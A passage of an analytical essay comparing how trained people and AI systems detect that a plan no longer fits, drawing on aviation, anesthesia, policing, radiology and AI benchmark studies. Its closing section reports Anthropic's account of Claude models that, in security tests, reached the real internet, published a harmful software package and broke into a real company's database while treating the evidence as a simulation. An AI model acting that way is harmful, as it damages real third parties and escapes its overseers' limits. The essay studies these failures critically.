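Other remedies have had mixed success too. In the USS Iowa experiment, half the participants filled in a matrix with a column for each theory and a row for each item of evidence. Intelligence agencies call this method analysis of competing hypotheses, and its advocates expect it to draw attention to evidence against a favored theory. It reduced the bias, but only among people who had never worked as analysts. With 24 participants divided by method and experience, the groups averaged six people each, so the difference between analysts and others may well be due to chance. Still, the experiment did not show that the matrix helps experienced analysts.

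None of these experiments tested whether the gains lasted. The Newport officers took their final test on the day of the training, when they were already tired, the Monterey officers within two weeks of starting, and the army officers straight after the course. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 1996 that later studies should examine how long the effects last, and they worried that officers might forget the methods just when they needed them. The army went on to use parts of the course at its staff college, where students estimated that their expertise had risen by 20 percent. Their estimate is weak evidence of what they would do in a command post two years later.

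### Training subordinates to read their commander

More recent army research has focused on the problem Shattuck identified, that subordinates and commanders understand an order differently. In *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014) tested a folding pocket card for company commanders with 166 soldiers in 49 small teams. The card helps the commander invent a scenario, ask "what if" questions and compare the subordinates' reasoning with his or her own. After a discussion of 45 to 75 minutes, subordinates' answers to a questionnaire matched their leader's more closely than before, and 70 percent of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent.

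Orvis and colleagues had no comparison group, and they gave the second questionnaire immediately after the discussion. Some of the teams were strangers grouped at random, with one of them playing the commander. People who have just spent an hour hearing a colleague's opinions ought to be better at predicting them. The researchers did not test how the teams responded when a plan stopped working, so their result can't be compared with Shattuck's 53 percent.

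Shattuck had proposed a way to do that in any battalion. The executive officer writes three to five situation reports in which the mission is blocked or has succeeded unexpectedly. The commander and each subordinate separately reason aloud about the reports on video, then watch the recordings together. The recordings would show whether an officer had misread a report or had understood it and chosen something else. Shattuck expected the method to bring a dramatic improvement in units with a healthy command climate, but he gave no before-and-after figures. A battalion could collect those figures by repeating the exercise every year, and could count false alarms by including a few reports in which the original plan still fit.

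## Pilots, doctors and police: measured failures under surprise and stress

Researchers have studied far more pilots than company commanders, and they have also put doctors and police officers through staged emergencies. The failure rates are often high, but not all of them count against the premise that trained people notice when a plan stops fitting. A pilot who sees a thunderstorm and flies into it did notice the danger, unlike a radiologist who misses a tumor.

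### Landing when the rules require another try

An airliner's approach is stable if, by a set height above the ground, the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and rate of descent, and ready to land. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry body, has recommended a height of 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. Under most airlines' rules, if the approach is unstable below that height, the plan to land no longer fits and the crew must make a go-around, climbing away and trying again.

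Flight crews rarely go around (abandon the landing) when an approach is unstable. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, cited research showing that 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches are unstable and that crews continue to a landing in 95 to 97 percent of those. Out of 10,000 approaches, about 375 would be unstable, and about 15 of those crews would go around.

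A survey of 2,340 pilots for the same project suggests that most of the other 360 crews knew something was wrong. If they had not, the case for relying on people would be much weaker. The researchers randomly assigned pilots who had recently experienced both outcomes to recall either a go-around or a landing from an unstable approach. Among those who recalled a landing in which the aircraft was more than 20 knots too fast, 71 percent said that the crew had considered or discussed the speed. The figure was 69 percent for a wrong flight path and 62 percent for descending too fast. Nearly half of the pilots who recalled landing had discussed a go-around.

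These pilots differed in how they judged the danger. They rated the risk from the instability at 2.4 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.2 among pilots who recalled going around. Looking back, they tended to agree that they should have decided differently. Most of these failures therefore came after the crew had noticed the problem, when they had to judge whether the landing would still work and act on that judgment.

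The survey could not count unstable approaches that pilots never recognized, though, because pilots chose which events to describe from memory. The events were also about three years old on average, and pilots may remember noticing more than they did at the time after thinking about a bad landing for that long.

Also, the plan probably still fit in some cases. Many pilots thought the criteria were unrealistic. They said that an aircraft should be on the right path by about 800 feet, but that they could correct its speed and descent as late as 500 feet. Going around is also risky, and crews report a potentially hazardous outcome in one of every ten go-arounds. A crew that lands from a slightly fast approach on a long, dry runway may be using the judgment that mission command requires.

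A couple of airlines told the researchers informally that their crews complied nearly 100 percent of the time. Those companies probably made it clear that they expected a go-around, since their pilots are unlikely to be thirty times better at noticing excess speed.

The rule also leaves a gap after the approach. Over a 16-year period, just over half of the landings that ended off the runway followed a fully stable approach, and the aircraft became unstable only during the landing itself. At a fixed height, crews usually call out whether the approach is stable, but after that there may be no formal call to prompt them to check again.

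### Flying into thunderstorms

Rhoda and Pawlak (1999), in *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, measured crews' behavior directly by combining weather radar with the tracks of aircraft arriving at Dallas during 63 hours on nine stormy days in 1997. About 4,300 aircraft arrived, and 1,279 of them met storm cells, some more than once. The aircraft flew through the cell in 1,310 of the 1,952 encounters.

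Many of the storm cells were weak. Air traffic controllers have a rule of thumb that pilots avoid rain of level 3 or higher on a six-level scale. This was roughly true more than 25 kilometers from the airport, where crews flew through heavy weather in 157 of 611 encounters (26 percent). Within 25 kilometers, they flew through it in 266 of 297 (90 percent).

Lack of knowledge about thunderstorms doesn't explain why pilots fly into them in the last 25 kilometers. Some of the reasons Rhoda and Pawlak suggested involve noticing: the aircraft's radar picks up clutter from the ground, the aircraft may be below the core of the storm, and a busy crew has less time to look out of the window. Others involve acting. A crew close to the runway has little room to turn without losing its place in the landing sequence, and may then have to circle or divert. Rhoda and Pawlak wrote that nobody could say why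 the pilots flew on without interviewing them, so the 90 percent can't be attributed to any one step.

Crews also entered heavy weather more often when another aircraft had used the route within the past ten minutes (344 of 610 encounters) than when none had (79 of 298). Part of this gap may reflect distance from the airport, since streams of traffic merge near it. Following can also be sensible, because another aircraft's recent safe passage is evidence about the storm. But Rhoda and Pawlak warned that dangerous wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, can build up in the few minutes between one aircraft and the next.

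Crews turned aside in 60 percent of encounters with storm cells that had strong lightning by day, and in 31 percent at night. This difference is the clearest hint of a failure to notice, because darkness may have hidden the shape of the clouds. However, there were only 42 such encounters at night, and the storms may have differed in other ways.

### Two crews that pressed on

In *The Limits of Expertise*, Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos (2006) studied the 19 American airline accidents between 1991 and 2000 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. They asked why any crew that knew only what the accident crew knew might have made the same mistakes. Berman and Dismukes saw signs of plan continuation error in at least nine of the accidents.

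Controllers brought Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 in high and fast to Burbank, California, in March 2000. A thousand feet above the runway, it was more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the desired rate. A warning system repeatedly called out "sink rate" and "pull up". The captain could see that he was high and tried to slow down, but he said afterwards that he had no idea he was going so fast. The first officer could see that the approach was outside the limits but said nothing, because the captain was already doing all he could to correct it. The aircraft touched down at 182 knots, went through a fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a service station.

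The pilots of Flight 1420 knew about the thunderstorms before the Little Rock accident and carried on, but slides from NASA (2009) describe two problems that may have made the danger harder to judge. The controllers' directions turned the aircraft's radar away from the airport, so the crew could not watch the storm there for seven minutes. Then a report gave the wind as coming from 350 degrees at 30 knots, gusting to 45. The first officer read it back as 030 degrees at 45, and the controller did not catch the mistake.

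The runway pointed to roughly 040 degrees. The real gusts would have produced a crosswind of about 34 knots (45 times the sine of 50 degrees). The first officer understood the 45-knot wind to be from 030 degrees, which would have produced a crosswind of only about 8 knots, within the limits for landing. He may simply have misheard, but the mistake happened to suit the plan to land. The crew therefore knew about the storm but underestimated how bad the landing would be.

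### A blocked breathing tube

The best evidence on how people get stuck in a wrong reading of a situation, and how they get out of it, comes from anesthesia. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) draws on an experiment in which Rudolph put 39 advanced trainees in a simulated operating room, with a computer-controlled mannequin as the patient. Each trainee took over the anesthesia of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix out. Soon her blood oxygen began to fall because the ventilator could not get enough air into her lungs.

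An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too small a dose of the paralyzing drug could have caused this, but there was evidence against each. The true cause was mucus partly blocking the breathing tube, a problem anesthetists learn about in training. Nine of the 39 diagnosed it, and seven resolved it. Rudolph sorted the doctors into four patterns, shown here with each group's averages.

| Pattern | Doctors | Different diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favorite | Treatment steps tried per diagnosis | Resolved the problem |
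|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Vagabonding | 17 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 7 |

The fixated doctors quickly settled on a plausible but wrong diagnosis and kept coming back to it. Most of them kept giving the same treatment and took the results as support for that diagnosis, as Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2007) described in *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking*. The "vagabonds" thought of plenty of diagnoses but jumped from one to the next without testing any properly.

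Thirty-two of the 39 doctors, or 82 percent, did not resolve the emergency, but far fewer failed without showing doubt. The vagabonds, who moved from one diagnosis to another, were hardly confident, and a colleague could hear that they needed help. Only the fixated doctors stayed confident in a wrong diagnosis. They were 28 percent of the group, with a 95 percent interval of about 17 to 44 percent because the sample was so small. Even they could see that the patient was in trouble, but they were wrong about the cause.

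The adaptive doctors considered five diagnoses on average rather than guessing right at once. They recovered from wrong guesses by using treatments as tests. A doctor who suspects a blockage can try to pass something down the breathing tube, and if it goes through, the tube isn't blocked. When the standard steps for one diagnosis did not help, these doctors moved on to another.

Morrison and colleagues built a computer model to explain the patterns. In the model, the more plausible a diagnosis seems, the less weight the doctor gives to new evidence, while a rival diagnosis gains ground as long as the patient fails to improve. They made the first three diagnoses wrong and the fourth right, then varied how strongly confidence reduced the weight of evidence. When the effect was strong, the doctor never left the first diagnosis. When it was weak, she reached the correct one but dropped it before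 her tests could confirm it, and at levels in between she solved the problem.

Dropping a correct diagnosis is the medical version of a false alarm. The modelers designed their equations to reproduce the four patterns, so the match is only weak evidence for the model. But the model makes it plausible that a strong enough cure for fixation would turn fixated doctors into vagabonds. It also suggests that running tests faster could avoid both problems, because it let simulated doctors keep a correct diagnosis they would otherwise have dropped.

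Other simulator studies are fairly consistent with this. In *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents*, subjects handled a series of emergencies on a personal computer simulator, and 63 percent of them became fixated or failed to revise a plan at least once when the signs contradicted it. If there were four emergencies and the mistake was equally likely in each, independently of the others, the rate for a single emergency would be about 22 percent. The rate probably varied a good deal between emergencies. Every experienced anesthetist recognized a breathing tube that had gone into the esophagus, but only 40 percent of the subjects diagnosed a severe allergic reaction.

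Fully qualified doctors may do better than trainees. In *Simulation-based Assessment of the Management of Critical Events by Board-certified Anesthesiologists* (2017), they completed about 80 percent of the critical steps in simulated emergencies. That score measures both noticing and treating, so it can't be compared directly with the 28 percent. Rudolph, in *Into the big muddy and out again*, traced the failures she saw to weak reflection and communication, not to gaps in technical knowledge, which suggests that more medical knowledge would not have helped the trainees much.

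### Missing what nobody told them to look for

The trainees at least had a falling oxygen reading as a sign that something was wrong. People can also miss something entirely when they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, viewers count basketball passes in a video, and about half fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

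*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research on professionals. Daniel Simons, a co-author, had earlier run an experiment with Michael Schlosser in which police made a simulated traffic stop with a gun in plain view on the dashboard. About 58 percent of the trainees and 33 percent of the experienced officers did not notice the gun.

Experience helped in that study, but it doesn't always. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a picture of a gorilla in a fingerprint and asked people to match prints. Professional analysts missed a large gorilla more often than novices did. Robson and Tangen thought skill probably caused this, because experts learn to ignore whatever doesn't help them make a match. Unlike a gun to a police officer, the gorilla was irrelevant to the analysts' work. Hults and colleagues called the wider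 evidence on expertise mixed, and noted that most of the studies outside medicine were small.

The same doubt applies to the most famous result about doctors. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe inserted an image of a gorilla into lung scans, and 20 of 24 radiologists who were searching for small nodules failed to report it. Most of those who missed it had looked straight at it, so trained people can look at something odd without noticing it. But the gorilla was unlike anything in a real scan, and a radiologist who has learned to ignore everything except disease is doing the job well.

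Hults and colleagues describe a test with brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. In routine readings, neuroradiologists missed the lesions in 21 patients, or 35 percent. Two radiologists who knew what kind of lesion to look for missed them in an average of 4.5 patients, or 7.5 percent. The scans were the same, so poor images don't explain most of the misses in the routine readings. An officer who has heard that the enemy might use the ford would probably have a similar advantage over one who hasn't.

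Hults and colleagues pointed out that many medical studies of this kind don't strictly demonstrate inattentional blindness, which requires the object to be entirely unexpected and irrelevant to the task. A radiologist always half expects to find something. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy but not for counting misses, since the patient is just as badly off.

Simons and colleagues pooled 74 samples from 38 articles and found little sign that working memory and attention abilities predict who will notice something truly unexpected, even though people who score higher on them do better at many tasks that require divided attention. If that is right, an army can't use ability tests to select lieutenants who will notice surprises, but it can train them on more kinds of surprise so that fewer things are unexpected.

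### What stress adds

None of these studies compared calm professionals with frightened ones, so they can't show how much of the failure was due to stress. In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan made a similar comparison with 101 students, who solved multiple-choice problems on a computer, some of them under threat of electric shocks. Although there was no time limit, the threatened students were more likely to answer before looking at all the options, and they went through the options in a less orderly way.

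Keinan's students could view every option on a screen. A doctor or an officer has to think of the options first, so stopping early may be a bigger problem for them. A doctor who settles on asthma without thinking of a blocked tube has made much the same mistake as a student who answered before the last option appeared.

Berman and Dismukes described two further effects of acute stress. It narrows attention, which makes a sign at the edge of the scene easier to miss. It also reduces working memory, the information a person can keep in mind at once, which makes it harder to recognize a misfit that shows only when several signs are combined. The crew of Flight 1420 received reports of shifting wind, gusts, heavy rain and poor visibility over several minutes. Together, these reports meant that the storm had reached the airport, but the pilots had to remember the earlier ones while flying a difficult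 approach after more than 16 hours awake.

Pressing on also creates more work, which makes it harder to reconsider. A crew that comes in too fast has less time for each task, falls behind, and starts dealing with events one by one. According to Berman and Dismukes, overloaded crews often stop asking whether the approach will work. They advised crews to ask these questions while there is still time to think: "What if our assumptions are wrong? How will we know?"

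Trained people also fail without stress. The neuroradiologists were reading scans, not handling an emergency, and Shattuck's company commanders answered their reports in garrison.

### Crews that never reach the accident file

As with the Vincennes, accident files leave out the crews that avoided an accident. Suppose 1,000 crews reach an airport just as a storm does. Nine hundred turn away, 100 press on, and one of those 100 crashes. The accident file covers only the crew that crashed, so a reader might conclude that crews generally press on, even though most turned away.

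The nine cases in 19 have this defect because all 19 were accidents. They show how often crews that crashed had held on to a plan, but we can't use them to work out how often crews in general hold on to a plan, or how often doing so ends in a crash. Dismukes and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew what share of airline pilots would have coped with the rare emergencies in their sample, and that other aircraft may have landed safely a minute or two before an accident.

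The Dallas tracks don't have that defect, because they include the crews that landed safely. They show that pressing on near an airport was normal on those nine days, so the accident files may not exaggerate how common it is, though they do exaggerate how often it ends badly.

Successful recoveries are even harder to count. Dismukes and colleagues noted that when crews make a slip, such as forgetting to set the flaps, they usually catch it or it does no harm. The psychologist James Reason, who spent much of his career studying human error, later wrote about heroic recoveries as well as unsafe acts. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel has argued for studying ordinary work that goes right.

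Experiments do count recoveries, but the experimenter chooses the situation. Trainers have little reason to stage an emergency that every doctor solves, which raises the failure rate. But doctors expect trouble in a simulator, which lowers the rate, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Some laboratory surprises, unlike the gorilla, are relevant to the task. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which people looked at road scenes for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive. Although their task was to look for danger, about 10 percent did not report a child running toward the road, and over half missed an adult or a child standing close to it. But a driver on a real road would usually have time for a second look.

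### The rates worth keeping

A rate of silent failure should come from a sample that includes successes, and it should concern a sign that mattered to the task. It should also measure whether people noticed or understood the sign, not whether they decided to carry on. These criteria exclude the figures of 95 to 97 percent for unstable approaches, 90 percent for storm encounters near Dallas and nine in 19 for accidents, as well as the result for the gorilla in the lung scans.

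The three remaining figures for people with substantial training are surprisingly close: 28 percent of the anesthesia trainees became fixated on a wrong diagnosis, 33 percent of experienced police officers missed the gun, and 35 percent of routine readings missed the brain lesions. The studies are small and differ from one another, so the agreement is partly luck. A failure rate of about 20 to 45 percent would be a fairer summary for an important sign that people do not expect. Police trainees did worse, at 58 percent, and the radiologists who knew what to look for did much better, at 7.5 percent.

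These rates come from difficult cases, so they don't show that trained people misread a third of what happens to them. They are still high enough that it is unsafe to assume a trained officer will notice. They also leave out false alarms. The police figures, for example, don't include a matching test with a phone or wallet on the dashboard, so they can't show how many of the officers who spotted the gun would also have seen one that wasn't there.

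## How often machines miss that the situation has changed

A drone watching the ford would usually start with a classifier, a program that sorts camera images into categories. The classifier handles much of the first two steps, noticing a sign and recognizing what it means, and it can get both wrong and still give its answer a high confidence score.

### Why a classifier can be confident about something new

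A typical classifier computes a score for each of its categories, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual method, softmax, raises the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose a network has only three categories, tanks, trucks and supply dumps, and a blurry tank gets scores of 2, 1 and 0. The percentages are 67, 24 and 9.

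An unfamiliar object can push the scores far above any seen in training. The network may have learned to count long straight edges and a flat top toward "tank". A snow-covered ambulance under a net might have more of both than any tank in the training pictures, and in many networks the scores keep growing as such features get stronger. If the ambulance scores 7 for "tank" and 3.5 and 0 for the two alternatives, the network's confidence in "tank" is 97 percent. As with the static that networks labeled as animals, the percentage means only that "tank" fits better than the alternatives.

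Engineers can add a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs. The simplest detector flags any picture whose top percentage is low, so it would miss the ambulance. More complex detectors measure how far a picture lies from the training examples inside the network, or check whether several separately trained networks give the same answer. Detectors generally work well when the new object is nothing like the training data, but much less well when it resembles a known category, as an ambulance resembles a truck.

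Detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose a drone encounters 10,000 objects, 100 of them of an unfamiliar kind, and its detector flags 90 of those but also 5 percent of the familiar ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags (15 percent) will be correct, and it will miss ten unfamiliar objects.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would not help at the bypassed bridge. The enemy column consists of ordinary tanks and trucks, which the classifier has seen thousands of times, but their location means the plan no longer fits. To recognize that, a program has to relate the camera images to the commander's purpose. General-purpose language models are the obvious candidates, and researchers have tested them on several related tasks.

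### Familiar-looking problems with unusual answers

In psychology, the *Einstellung* effect occurs when a habitual method keeps someone from seeing that a problem needs a different one. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 multiple-choice medical questions, called mARC-QA, to produce this effect in language models. In one question, a patient is taking a blood thinner, which in exam questions often leads to a brain hemorrhage, but that is impossible here because the patient has no brain. Fifty-three of the questions included an option to ask for more information.

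Five doctors averaged 66 percent. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52 percent, and OpenAI's o1 scored 48 percent. o1's answer to a question about taking blood pressure from an amputated limb was to use a special forehead cuff, which does not exist.

The researchers also measured each model's confidence by asking it every question 15 times, changing only the patient's age by a few days, and checking how consistent its answers were. Even the best models were overconfident, so many of their wrong answers came with high confidence. The doctors took the test once, so there is no comparable measure of how often they were confidently wrong.

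The comparison was not quite even. The researchers designed the questions around a suspected weakness of the models, but the doctors had only two hours for 100 questions, or 72 seconds each, and many questions were outside their specialties. Most of the doctors got the same 20 questions wrong, and their average on those was 36 percent. Those questions were not especially hard for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 51 percent on them, almost the same as on the whole test.

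These models date from around the end of 2024. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions on a much larger and newer group of models, which averaged 37 percent. That average includes very small models, so it gives little idea of how the best ones did.

*MedEinst* (2026), a later test of the same effect, sorted the errors of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B into three kinds. In the first, the model's written reasoning left out the decisive evidence. In the second, the reasoning included the evidence, but the model still chose the most likely diagnosis without testing it. In the third, which the researchers associated with advanced models such as GPT-5, the model invented a medical mechanism to make the contradictory finding fit the wrong diagnosis.

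That third error is close to scenario fulfillment, because the model bends evidence to fit an expected story. It is even closer to what the army analysts did in the 1989 experiment. They reported the contrary evidence correctly but dismissed it as enemy deception, whereas the man on the Vincennes apparently reported the wrong number.

### Questions that have no answer

A subordinate who lacks the information to decide should say so. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 language models would do this on more than 35,000 questions that they could not properly answer. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or concern events after the model's training.

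Models almost always declined to answer one set of questions about things nobody knows, but almost never declined to answer one set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better at this than smaller ones. On questions whose answers had changed since training, the more accurate models tended to decline less often. That is worrying for a military system, which would have to work in a world that has changed since its training.

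Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made things worse. Two models with this training declined to answer 24 percent less often on average than the models they were built from. Their written reasoning sometimes expressed uncertainty, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found a similar pattern in reasoning models, whose internal signals distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones even though the models answered both. In these cases the models fail at the fourth step, telling others, so an operator who saw only the answer would have no warning.

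Unlike most of the studies of people, AbstentionBench also included questions that the models should have answered. Models were generally right when they declined, so false alarms were not the main problem. Carefully written instructions made models decline more often. The models are now old, and Kirichenko and colleagues did not test people on the questions. People also answer questions they should decline.

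### Right once and wrong the next time

A commander who relies on a subordinate needs good judgement every time, and an average score can hide how uneven a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

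Random mistakes alone would cause part of this drop. Someone who makes them on 3 percent of questions will get four in a row right only 89 percent of the time. People make such mistakes too when they are tired or careless, so a fair comparison would hold them to the same standard of repeated success. The choice of questions also made failure more likely, because the researchers started only from ones that at least one of five models had got wrong in earlier trials.

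Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. A drone's model could therefore reason well about a report of engines upstream and still miscount the vehicles in its own video.

Models can also fail when only the wording changes. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reworded school mathematics problems without changing the answers. The typical model failed at least one rewording of 18 percent of the problems it had solved. A similar share of military orders might go wrong depending on which officer wrote them, though nobody has tested this. Shattuck's company commanders also had trouble with terms like "delay".

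### Agents whose surroundings change

An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as typing commands on a computer. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested agents in situations much like the case at the bridge. They took tasks that a model had already solved, found an assumption its solution depended on, and made that assumption false without telling the agent. For example, a folder where the agent needed to save its work might no longer accept new files. The goal stayed the same, and the researchers checked that the agent could still reach it another way.

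When conditions changed, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84 to 53 percent on one set of tasks. On two harder sets, it fell from 64 to 38 percent and from 56 to 40 percent. A model's success under normal conditions poorly predicted how well it adapted. GPT-5.4-mini did better than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks (94.5 percent against 92.7) but much worse on the changed ones (61.9 against 74.7).

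The researchers also recorded how far each attempt got, which few of the human studies did. The table shows the share of two models' attempts that reached each stage on the first set of changed tasks.

| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized that something had changed | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

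GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both missed the change in about a fifth of attempts. When they recognized it, GPT-5.5 revised its strategy 96 percent of the time and Grok-4.20 only 59 percent. The weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed, much as the fixated doctors did.

A miss rate of 20 percent is at the low end of the 20 to 45 percent range for trained people facing an important sign they do not expect, but the tasks were very different. When a command fails, a computer usually returns an error message, which is much harder to overlook than a gun on a dashboard. The test also favored GPT-5.5, because the researchers used it to create the changes, kept only tasks it could solve at least once, and had it judge which stage each attempt had reached.

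When the researchers told the agents in advance what had changed, which no one would do for a jammed swarm, they recovered 72 percent of the lost performance on average. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in discovering and understanding the change rather than in dealing with it.

Training on normal tasks improved performance on both normal and changed tasks but did not narrow the gap between them. One training method raised a small model's success rate from 36 to 57 percent on normal tasks and from 7 to 11 percent on changed ones. Another raised the rates to 69 and 26 percent. When the researchers used the first method on a mix of normal and changed versions of the same tasks, success on changed tasks reached 29 percent, with no loss on normal ones. The gap was then 30 percentage points, compared with 46 when the same method used only normal tasks.

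In other tests the change comes while the agent is working. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 227 tasks, such as buying the cheapest available flight when prices shift halfway through. Some tasks become impossible, and the agent has to recognize this and tell the user. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 35 percent of tasks. Typical errors included acting on outdated information, misjudging what had changed, and failing to check whether the new plan had worked. Some of these tasks would be hard even if nothing changed, so we can't attribute all of the 65 percent failure rate to the changes.

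The commander's purpose may also change. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on conversations in which a user withdraws or replaces earlier instructions. As the amount of withdrawn material grew, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 because old instructions kept influencing the result. In a separate test, having the model keep an explicit list of the current requirements raised scores from 0.367 to 0.467.

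*SoK* (2026), a survey of the reusable skills that engineers give to agents, found that monitoring for gradual changes in an agent's surroundings was "largely absent from current systems". Without such monitoring, an agent might not discover that a procedure no longer works until after using it.

### Tests that score people and machines on the same tasks

Most of these studies compare models only with one another. The studies by Singh, Hui and Kirichenko and their colleagues measured how often models fail but have no human scores on the same tasks, so we can't tell whether trained people would do better. mARC-QA has a matched human score, but it comes from only five doctors and measures wrong answers of every kind.

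Another comparison uses computer games that nobody has played before. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. In the foundation's tests, people could solve all the games, while leading AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026.

*Schema* (2026) explains that the scoring compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time, and penalizes extra actions steeply. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets about a quarter of the credit for that level. The machines' scores therefore do not mean that they solved fewer than one game in a hundred. The human result also does not mean that every person solved every game. AI has advanced quickly since March, so the gap may be much smaller now.

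Even so, the result was strong evidence for the part of the brittleness objection that concerns coming up with an explanation for something new, the ability Hunter and Bowen emphasized. It is less informative about noticing that a plan no longer fits, because players of a new game know from the start that they don't know the rules, while the captain at the bridge thinks she understands her situation and has to discover that she is wrong.

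*CogGym* (2026) compares models with people on tasks from published psychology experiments. Two leading models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave overconfident judgments where people gave more graded ones. The two models also tended to fail on the same experiments.

### Claude models that took the real internet for a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic published the most detailed account of a machine misreading its situation, an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of text on a target machine belonging to a fictional organization. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

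The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which took almost 1,900 actions in a single run and reached the real internet after about 30 of them. It then published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public site from which programmers install software, to get its fictional target to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used access details from one of them to enter a real company's database. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies checking new packages for dangers. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

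Soon after settling on this plan, the model wrote that a protection on the site "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it wrote that uploading to the real site would be an attack and unacceptable, but then concluded that the site was probably simulated. From then on, it treated almost everything it found as part of an elaborate simulation. When the security companies' systems installed the package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

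To test whether the model could have recognized the evidence, Anthropic showed each piece separately to copies of Mythos 5 that had not been through the incident. The copies judged that 79 percent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labeled the evidence as real in only 1 percent of its actions.

Part of this difference comes from how Anthropic ran the comparison. It asked the copies directly whether each piece was real, while the original model was working on its task and did not mention the question in 27 percent of its actions. Likewise, the radiologists who knew what to look for missed far fewer lesions. The original model also had good reason to expect a simulation, because its instructions stated that it was in one.

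But a prior expectation should weaken as contrary evidence builds up. Suppose the model began with odds of 1,000 to 1 that everything was simulated, and each new piece of evidence was twice as likely to appear in a real system as in a simulated one. Ten independent pieces would bring the odds to about even. The pieces weren't fully independent, since a very good simulation could produce all of them, but the model never systematically tested whether the system was real. It also became less open to that possibility over time. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Just after it committed to the upload, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88 percent of its answers. By the time it published the package, it acknowledged this in almost none.

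A second model, an internal research system, did test whether it was on the real internet. After a long time on the question, it concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. Fresh copies of the model classified 66 percent of the evidence from that period as pointing to the real internet, but the original had classified only 31 percent that way. It later recognized the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of the replays, so it had stopped partly by luck.

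Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. Anthropic has not yet studied the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in the same depth.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported the first three incidents and described them as closer to operational failures, with models that seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, after learning more, Anthropic changed its explanation. It concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently.

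### How the incident compares with the Vincennes

Someone in authority had told both Mythos 5 and the crew of the Vincennes what to expect. The test instructions described a simulation, and the navy had standing instructions for crews to treat any aircraft coming out of Iran as an assumed enemy. Both then received accurate evidence. The model's tools returned signs that the systems were real, and the ship's consoles showed the airliner climbing.

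The correct explanation came up in each case but had little effect. An officer called out "possible COMAIR", and Rogers raised his hand and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that it might be on the real internet and dropped the idea one step later. The crew and the model then interpreted later evidence to fit their original explanations, so the airliner appeared to be diving and the security companies appeared to be part of the exercise.

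The evidence of bias is better for the machine than for the tactical information coordinator. Fogarty's experts could only infer that he had distorted what he saw, and there were other explanations, such as that he had confused range with altitude. They couldn't show the same console to a copy of him who had never heard the word "F-14". Anthropic could run a very similar test on the machine, and its answers changed.

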